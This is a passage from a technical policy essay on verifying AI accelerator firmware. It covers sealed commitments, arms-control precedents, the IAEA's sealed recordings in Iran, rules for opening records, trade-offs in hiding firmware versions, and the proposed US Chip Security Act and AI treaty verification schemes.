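The chip's signature may not stay secure for as long as the hash. If someone could forge the signature in 15 years, the operator could claim that the regulator had invented an incriminating record. Philippe and colleagues propose that each party sign its commitment for every period together with a hash of the previous one, which ties each commitment to all the earlier ones. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording the actions of AI agents, chains its records in a similar way and has an outside authority timestamp regular checkpoints. It also stores sensitive values as hash commitments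 that the owner can open later.

### Sealed declarations in arms control

Philippe and colleagues designed their scheme for talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the outset, but that would have given it a list of targets. Under the proposal, North Korean diplomats could instead bring a single 256-bit number that committed them to the entire list, then reveal the sites one at a time as the talks progressed. Two of the researchers, Glaser and Philippe, had proposed a similar scheme for warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017).

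The number is the root of a Merkle tree. The tree has a leaf for each of the 151,200 points on a grid over the map of North Korea, although only 100 to 200 sites were expected. Leaves for empty points hide the number of sites and help to expose sites missing from the list. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea could prove whether the site was on the list. If it wasn't, inspectors would visit.

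An operator could use a hash tree with a leaf for every serial number the vendor has issued. An inspector who found an accelerator in a warehouse could then ask the operator to open that chip's leaf. With 10,000 chips, the operator would need to send the regulator only one root a day, and opening one chip's record would take 14 more hashes. But the regulator couldn't check the chip's signature on a record until the operator opened it, so it would be safer to send the signed records too.

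Philippe and colleagues also seal information in layers. Opening the outer layer reveals a site's location and status, and opening a further layer reveals how many warheads it holds. A chip's record could have its security version numbers in the outer layer and its exact measurement in the inner one. If a dispute was only about a missing security fix, the operator might not have to reveal which firmware release the chip runs.

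*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) applies sealed lists to missile silos. In its example, a country with 300 silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100. It publishes a hash for each of the 200 silos it says are empty. Every six months, a public random number determines which entries the country reveals and which silo it must open for satellites to photograph. If the country secretly had 150 missiles and never moved them, 50 of the 200 entries would be false. Each draw would have a 25% chance of picking a false entry, and ten draws over five years would have a 94% chance of picking at least one.

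The random numbers could come from a service at the University of Chile, which draws on sources such as earthquake signals and public transport data. A regulator could use the same service to select chips, so that neither side could influence the choice. Patton and Podvig select the silo at random a day before the demonstration, because removing a missile takes hours. An operator can restart a chip with different firmware much faster, so the regulator should select from records it already holds.

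### The sealed recordings in Iran

These schemes are still proposals, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has relied on sealed records. In February 2021, Iran stopped the extra inspections it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. It agreed to let the agency's cameras and other instruments keep recording for three months, with the data under seal in Iran. According to USIP's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*, Iran said it would hand over the recordings if the United States lifted its sanctions and delete them otherwise.

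Iran extended the arrangement by one month. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that the agency then asked whether Iran would keep the data after 24 June, and had received no answer by 25 June. A later agreement kept the cameras running, but the agency still couldn't see the recordings.

The IAEA's June 2022 report of the same title describes how the arrangement broke down. An incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj in June 2021 had damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. New cameras didn't arrive there until December, and the agency couldn't be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in between. In June 2022, Iran had the agency remove all 27 cameras used to monitor the deal.

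Opening the surviving recordings would have left some questions unresolved. In its November 2022 report, the IAEA said it would first have to confirm that the recordings were intact and complete by comparing them with Iran's declarations. It also expected considerable difficulty with the five months since the cameras were removed. By its September 2025 report, the agency had concluded that it could no longer reconstruct Iran's production of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

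Cryptographic commitments would have solved only part of this problem. If the IAEA had held a hash of each day's recordings, it could have detected any later change to them, but it couldn't have used the hash to restore deleted data. An operator's m and r must also be protected from deletion. The operator could leave encrypted backups with a neutral party, or the chip could encrypt r to a shared escrow key.

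### Records in proposals for AI treaties

Proposals for verifying AI treaties also rely on records that someone checks later, but those records mostly cover what the chips compute. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities. A verifier repeats some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly starts from declarations and tries to account for all large-scale use of AI chips.

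The invented fleet has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month (10,000 × 24 × 30). If the operator could account for all but 100,000 of them, the rest would be far too few for a training run like DeepSeek V3's, which took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal comes closer to a sealed record. An AI chip would occasionally store a hash of the model weights held in its memory, and the developer would later have to show inspectors a training run that explained those hashes. Nobody seems to have published a full scheme for sealing the firmware measurements of AI chips, with rules for opening them.

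### Rules for opening a record

Before the first chip seals a record, the parties should agree on the reasons for opening one, such as traffic measurements above the cap or the discovery that a certified release never had the cap. In Iran, the condition was the end of American sanctions, which the inspectors could not control. But a regulator that could open any record at will would soon know every chip's firmware, which the seals are meant to prevent.

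A third party should decide whether a request meets the conditions. In a domestic case this could be a court, as in Kursawe and Stüble's proposal. A treaty could set up a panel and give it a deadline of a few days, because a long procedure would give a government time to hide something.

The panel should order the operator to open only the records needed to answer the question. For a dispute about one cluster in March, those are that cluster's records for March. The operator may not have to open even those if they are sealed with Pedersen commitments, because it could use a non-revocation proof to show that a chip was not running a particular faulty release.

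Routine openings of random records need a limit as well. Fifty a year would directly expose only 0.5% of the fleet, but operators tend to install the same release on whole clusters, so each opening is also evidence of what the neighbouring chips run. Drawing only from records at least six months old would make the opened records less useful to an attacker, but would also delay the discovery of false ones.

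The operator should have to keep its records for as long as a dispute could arise, and longer if one is under way. A fixed period that lapses unless both sides renew it, as in Iran, lets either side end the arrangement by doing nothing. The records need little storage. Daily records for 10,000 chips over five years come to 18.25 million, and m and r take up 64 bytes in each, for a total of about 1.2 GB. When the period ends, the operator can delete every copy of r, which makes the regulator's records permanently unreadable.

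Refusing to open a record needs a penalty at least as severe as the one for breaking the cap, or an operator that broke the cap would always refuse. The simplest rule is to treat a chip whose record the operator can't or won't open as uncapped from the last good record to the next one. Disks fail, so the rules could excuse a few losses and send an inspector to examine the chip instead. The allowance has to be small, because a dishonest operator would lose the records that incriminate it. An allowance of ten chips on any given day would be little help to someone planning a run on thousands.

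### What a seal can't preserve

An opened record proves only what the chip measured. Chen and colleagues note that a TPM's attestation describes only the platform's initial state. Opening an NVIDIA GPU's record would probably not reveal that someone had lifted the cap after startup or modified the kernel driver.

The records also don't cover the time between them. If the regulator sent its nonce every day at noon, an operator could run 7.0 every night, and every record would still contain 7.3. Sending nonces at unpredictable times makes this riskier for the operator. If the operator ran 7.0 for eight hours a day and the regulator sent one nonce at a random time each day, the operator would have less than a 2% chance of avoiding all the nonces for ten days. The regulator would have to require a reply in less time than a chip takes to restart, since the operator could otherwise switch to 7.3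 before replying.

A reset counter could reveal some of what happens between records. Current TPMs include a reset count in their signed reports. If an AI chip did the same and the count rose from 41 to 43 between two records, the regulator would know that the chip had restarted twice. It would still not know which firmware had run after the first restart, because there would be no record of it to open.

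## What can a regulator no longer check when exact versions are hidden?

Suppose a researcher finds a command that lifts the bandwidth cap in release 7.1 of the invented firmware. Releases 7.2 and 7.3 reject the command. The regulator wants to know which of the 10,000 chips have the flaw and whether the operator used it for a forbidden training run. How quickly the regulator can find out depends on what it collected before anyone knew about the flaw.

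### When release 7.1 proves flawed

A regulator with exact measurements can search its latest reports and list the 1,500 chips on 7.1 within minutes, without contacting the operator. It can also see how long each chip has run that release. If each has run it for 90 days, the operator could have gained at most 1,500 × 24 × 90 = 3.24 million uncapped chip-hours from the flaw. DeepSeek V3's training took about 2.8 million, so the regulator would have good reason to inspect those machines.

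A regulator with property attestation has only a record of 10,000 passes, and it needs a new round of checks to find the flawed chips:

1. The certifier withdraws the certificate for 7.1 and adds the release to a public list of withdrawn configurations.
2. The regulator sends every chip a nonce and asks for a non-revocation proof, which shows that the chip's hidden configuration is not on the list.
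3. 8,500 chips pass, and the other 1,500 can't produce the proof.

The regulator still identifies the same 1,500 chips. It can also infer which release they run, because a chip that passed last week and fails just after 7.1 was added to the list is almost certainly running 7.1.

If the operator instead installs 7.3 on those chips before the nonces arrive, all 10,000 chips pass, and correctly, since every chip now has a working cap. But the regulator can't tell which chips used to run 7.1, or whether any did. For all it knows, the whole fleet ran without a cap for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Twelve days would have been enough for a training run like DeepSeek V3's.

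Sealed records from earlier checks would solve most of this problem. If the records are Pedersen commitments, the operator can prove that a chip was not running 7.1 when it was checked, but it cannot produce that proof for the 1,500 chips that were.

| | Exact versions | Properties only | Properties and sealed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,500 chips still run 7.1 | Existing reports identify them | They fail the new check | They fail the new check |
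| The operator has already updated them | Old reports identify them | All 10,000 pass, and nothing shows which ones ran 7.1 | The operator can't clear their old records |

The regulator could also try to act before the operator does. It would send the new list and the nonces together, before the flaw became public, and require an answer in less time than a chip needs to restart. For this to work, the researcher and the vendor would have to tell the regulator about the flaw before they told the vendor's customers. Speed wouldn't help if the operator had found the flaw itself, used it and then updated.

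### Flaws that nobody has reported

A list of withdrawn releases helps only once someone knows which releases belong on it. Exact version reports can raise suspicion earlier. Suppose an operator moves 9,900 chips to version 7.3 within a month but keeps 100 on 7.1 for a year. The operator may have old software that doesn't work with the new firmware, or it may have found a way around the cap in 7.1 and want to keep it. A regulator that saw the versions could ask about those 100 chips or measure their traffic. If it saw only that every chip passed, it would have no reason to pick those 100 over any others. This loss is probably the hardest to make up for, because the regulator can't request a proof about something it hasn't thought of.

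The regulator also can't act on its own judgement of a version. Its engineers might read about the flaw in 7.1 and suspect a similar one in 7.2. If the regulator could see exact versions, it could test some of the 3,500 chips on 7.2 or require the operator to update them. When they are hidden, it would first have to persuade the certifier to withdraw the certificate. It could still study every release on the public list, but it wouldn't know which ones are common and might spend months on firmware that hardly anyone runs.

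Bias by the certifier is easier to detect, as long as the list of certificates is public. If a certifier took 20 days to approve one vendor's releases and 120 days for a competitor's, the submission and certificate dates would show this even though nobody knew which chip ran what. The regulator would only lack the number of chips that benefited. If the certificates were secret too, it would see only that one vendor's chips passed more often, which could also mean that this vendor writes better firmware.

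### What hiding versions gains

The most commonly cited benefit of hiding versions is security, because a list of versions shows an attacker which chips are weak. Without the list, an attacker who picks chips at random has a 15% chance of finding one on 7.1 and needs about seven attempts on average. That is a modest obstacle, and if operators install the same release on whole clusters, one successful attempt also identifies the neighbouring chips as weak. Hiding versions helps more when each failed attempt risks detection. It also prevents a thief who breaks into the regulator's database from getting a list of weak chips from every operator in the country. No measurements support these arguments. Fast patching would protect the 1,500 chips on 7.1 better than secrecy would.

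The argument about trade secrets is weaker for ordinary firmware. A version number reveals little if the vendor sells the same release to everyone and publishes notes about it, although it shows how slowly an operator patches. Operators that use NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already let NVIDIA see their driver versions. Secrecy would matter more for special firmware, though this claim too rests on argument, not evidence. For example, a rival state might be able to count the chips running a release made for one military customer.

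Some indirect evidence bears on whether foreign hosts would accept checks more readily. Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* says that American calls for tracking chips led China's cybersecurity regulator to question NVIDIA about backdoors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says NVIDIA worries that distrust among overseas customers could cost it market share. The article also presents the argument that mandatory tracking could drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, though it notes that those suppliers' chips are still far behind.

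But these objections are about location and backdoors, and hiding the firmware version would address neither. A government that fears a backdoor would want to see more of the firmware. Other incentives may also matter more than privacy. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, explains that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol in Fleet Intelligence to be NVIDIA partners, a status that gives them preferential access to its chips. By default, the tool doesn't require them to share their locations with NVIDIA or the US government, so NVIDIA may have expected some of them to object to sharing them. Nobody seems to have asked hosts whether they would refuse a firmware check that reveals the version but accept one that hides it.

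### Who decides which releases to reject?

In 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble treated a verifier's power to favour some configurations as a harm, and the early research tried to remove it. But a regulator may need that power, and should use it to reject chips running firmware 7.1.

Hiding versions doesn't fully remove that power. Whoever controls the list of withdrawn releases can add 7.2 to it and make 3,500 chips fail attestation, even if the regulator sees no measurements beforehand. To be protected, an operator or treaty partner needs a rule about who may change the list and for what reasons.

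Ordinary law may be enough to constrain a domestic regulator, since it would have to give reasons for rejecting a release and the operator could go to court. Rival states have no such court, and one of them might invent a security problem to disable its competitor's chips. A treaty could require a state that wants a release withdrawn to demonstrate a specific flaw to a technical panel. The withdrawal could take effect at once but lapse after, say, ten days unless the panel confirmed the flaw. That would limit the damage from a false claim without leaving a real flaw open for months.

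### Revealing part of the version

Security version numbers (SVNs) are one of several compromises between showing exact versions and showing only a pass. In the earlier example, release 7.1 had SVN 4, and releases 7.2 and 7.3 both had SVN 5. After the flaw in 7.1 was discovered, a regulator that set a minimum SVN could raise it from 4 to 5, and the 1,500 chips on 7.1 would fail. But if the flaw were in 7.2, the SVN couldn't distinguish its 3,500 chips from the 5,000 on 7.3.

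A chip that shows its SVN, instead of only proving that it meets the floor, can reveal its exact version. Release 7.1 is the only certified release with SVN 4, so any chip that showed a 4 and passed the bandwidth check would have to be running 7.1.

Another option is to reveal how many chips run each release but not which ones. Pedersen commitments are well suited to this because multiplying them adds up the values inside. Each chip would commit to b = 1 if it runs 7.1 and to b = 0 if it doesn't, with its own random number r. For n chips,

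C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ = g^(b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) · h^(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) mod P.

This example uses three chips and the small numbers from before, P = 23, g = 3 and h = 2. The first and third chips run version 7.1, and the random numbers for the three chips are 5, 3 and 4. The commitments are 4, 8 and 2, and their product, 64, leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. The operator reveals only the number of chips running 7.1, which is 2, and the sum of the random numbers, which is 12. The regulator checks that 3² · 2¹² also leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. It now knows that two of the three chips run 7.1, but not which two.

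Each chip would have to make and sign its own commitments, one for each release, because the operator could otherwise enter false values. The groups would also have to stay fixed, because a regulator that got totals for 10,000 chips and then for 9,999 of them could work out the release on the remaining chip. No AI chip is known to make and sign such commitments. A translator that sees the exact reports could sign the totals instead, but the regulator would then have to trust the translator.

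Operators could also publish their exact versions after a delay, or show them only to an inspector whom both sides trust. The options compare like this:

| What the regulator gets | When the flaw in 7.1 comes to light | If the operator has already updated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the SVN meets a floor | The 1,500 chips fail once the floor rises to 5 | All chips pass, and their past stays hidden | Several releases can share one SVN |
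| Daily totals by release | It knows that 1,500 chips have the flaw, but not which | Old totals still show 1,500 chips on 7.1 | A total reveals every chip's release if they all run the same one |
| Exact versions after six months | Nothing new about the past six months | It gets the full history six months late | A large training run could be over long before |
| Exact versions for an inspector only | The inspector can name the 1,500 chips at once | The inspector's old reports still identify them | Both sides have to trust the inspector, and a leak exposes the whole fleet |

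Daily totals would help the regulator notice the 100 chips that an operator left on 7.1, because they would show a small group that never updated. The regulator could then ask for an explanation or have the inspector examine that group. For rival states, totals combined with sealed records seem like the best compromise, since the regulator would know the size of a problem immediately and could identify the chips later.

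A domestic regulator may not need a compromise. The advantages of hiding versions from it are small or unproven, and it could protect exact reports under the same confidentiality rules that cover other business secrets, though it would still have to secure its database.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

Current US legislation is mostly about where chips are. The Senate's *Chip Security Act*, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also have required the government to study further measures, including "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function.

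A later version is in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a *chip security mechanism* for exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", such as a country under a US arms embargo. The possible mechanisms are

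- regular audits or inventories at the approved site,
- regular confirmations by a US-based or otherwise reliable company that all the chips are accounted for,
- a location check based on how fast the chip answers a trusted server, and
- other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The amendment uses the word "attestations" for company confirmations, which do not involve signed measurements from a chip. None of the options requires proof of a firmware property. The amendment no longer mentions workload verification or changing the function of stolen chips.

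The location check does resemble property-based attestation, in that the regulator learns the property it cares about without learning the exact value. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip signs its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, this rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, without revealing which building the chip is in.

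This method is also fairly cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that the method would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Transformer reports that someone has already demonstrated it on H100s.

But even a location check depends on firmware. If a flaw let smugglers copy the chip's private key, a machine in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China. The amendment refers to "secure software- or firmware-enabled mechanisms" but doesn't define what makes them secure. After discovering such a flaw, the Commerce Department would need to know which chips had it, just as the regulator did with release 7.1. The final rule may require companies to report evidence of tampering, which isn't the same as reporting firmware versions.

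The amendment might allow the government to require some firmware checks later. Within two years, and then every year for three years, the government would have to assess ways to improve the mechanisms, including methods that prevent tampering. It could later require some of these improvements, and would have to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. Proof that a chip runs untampered firmware might qualify. A bandwidth cap is much less likely, because the amendment explicitly doesn't direct the government to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability. The amendment also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States.

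The Bureau of Industry and Security would have few people to examine firmware. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version of the bill a House committee approved in March 2026 would require the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees at the bureau, costing $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports.

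The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Lobby's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*, records a committee vote of 42 to 0 on 26 March. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported plans to add it to the Senate's defence bill, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) confirms that it was in the Senate version by November. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed to include it in the final package on 3 December. The sources said the text had changed little. Congress had not yet released the final version or voted on it, but it has passed the defence package every year for half a century.

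The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could meet them, though they had never put this in writing (Infobae relays the interview). Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. That law would depend much more on what the firmware does, because a licence is useless if the firmware lets the chip run without one.

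An earlier American rule, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, did include bandwidth. According to Ansari, it required companies to report computing clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and a networking bandwidth of 100 Gbit/s (12.5 GB/s). The order required no proof from the chips, and the government revoked it in January 2025.

### What proposals for treaties require

Proposals for agreements between states cover more than the location of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider how two countries could verify where their AI chips are, whether known chips are taking part in a large training run, and whether an evaluation used the real AI model. They assume that a government with large resources may try to cheat.

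Bandwidth limits are among the methods they find most promising for detecting training. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside, which is enough for a chatbot's answers but not for training across many such groups. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the group produces 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second at 4 bytes each. It then needs to send out only 0.4 MB/s. Training a model with 100 billion parameters together with other groups might require exchanging 200 GB of adjustments at a time, which would take almost six days at that speed. Compression and less frequent exchanges would reduce the time needed, so the limit would need a safety margin.

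Scher and Thiergart think this limit needs only minor changes to existing technology, physical access to the data centre, and monitoring, but no access to the code that runs there. Inspectors could check the cables and the equipment that connects the group to the outside. The regulator would then not need a certificate for the GPUs' firmware, but it would still have to trust the firmware of any device that imposes the limit.

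Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing for evaluations, so that a chip runs only code that both countries have approved. This is close to exact attestation, because both sides need to know which program is running. It keeps the model secret without requiring the evaluation program to be secret too.

More ambitious proposals would depend on firmware properties, even if they don't use the term. Ansari describes a "Global Compute Pause Button" with limits on the number of operations a chip may perform, licences that work offline and registries of chips. He also mentions a suggestion to adapt H100s' existing counters for NVLink and PCIe traffic and add logic that enforces a licensed maximum. That would be very similar to the invented cap. But NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest of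 the available designs against a hostile operator. A regulator would need to know that the firmware doesn't falsify the counts.

Ansari writes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip metering, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Until then, Scher and Thiergart expect physical inspections to replace many of the technical checks. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips could also read their exact firmware versions, and the two states could agree that the inspector reports only the number of chips on each release.
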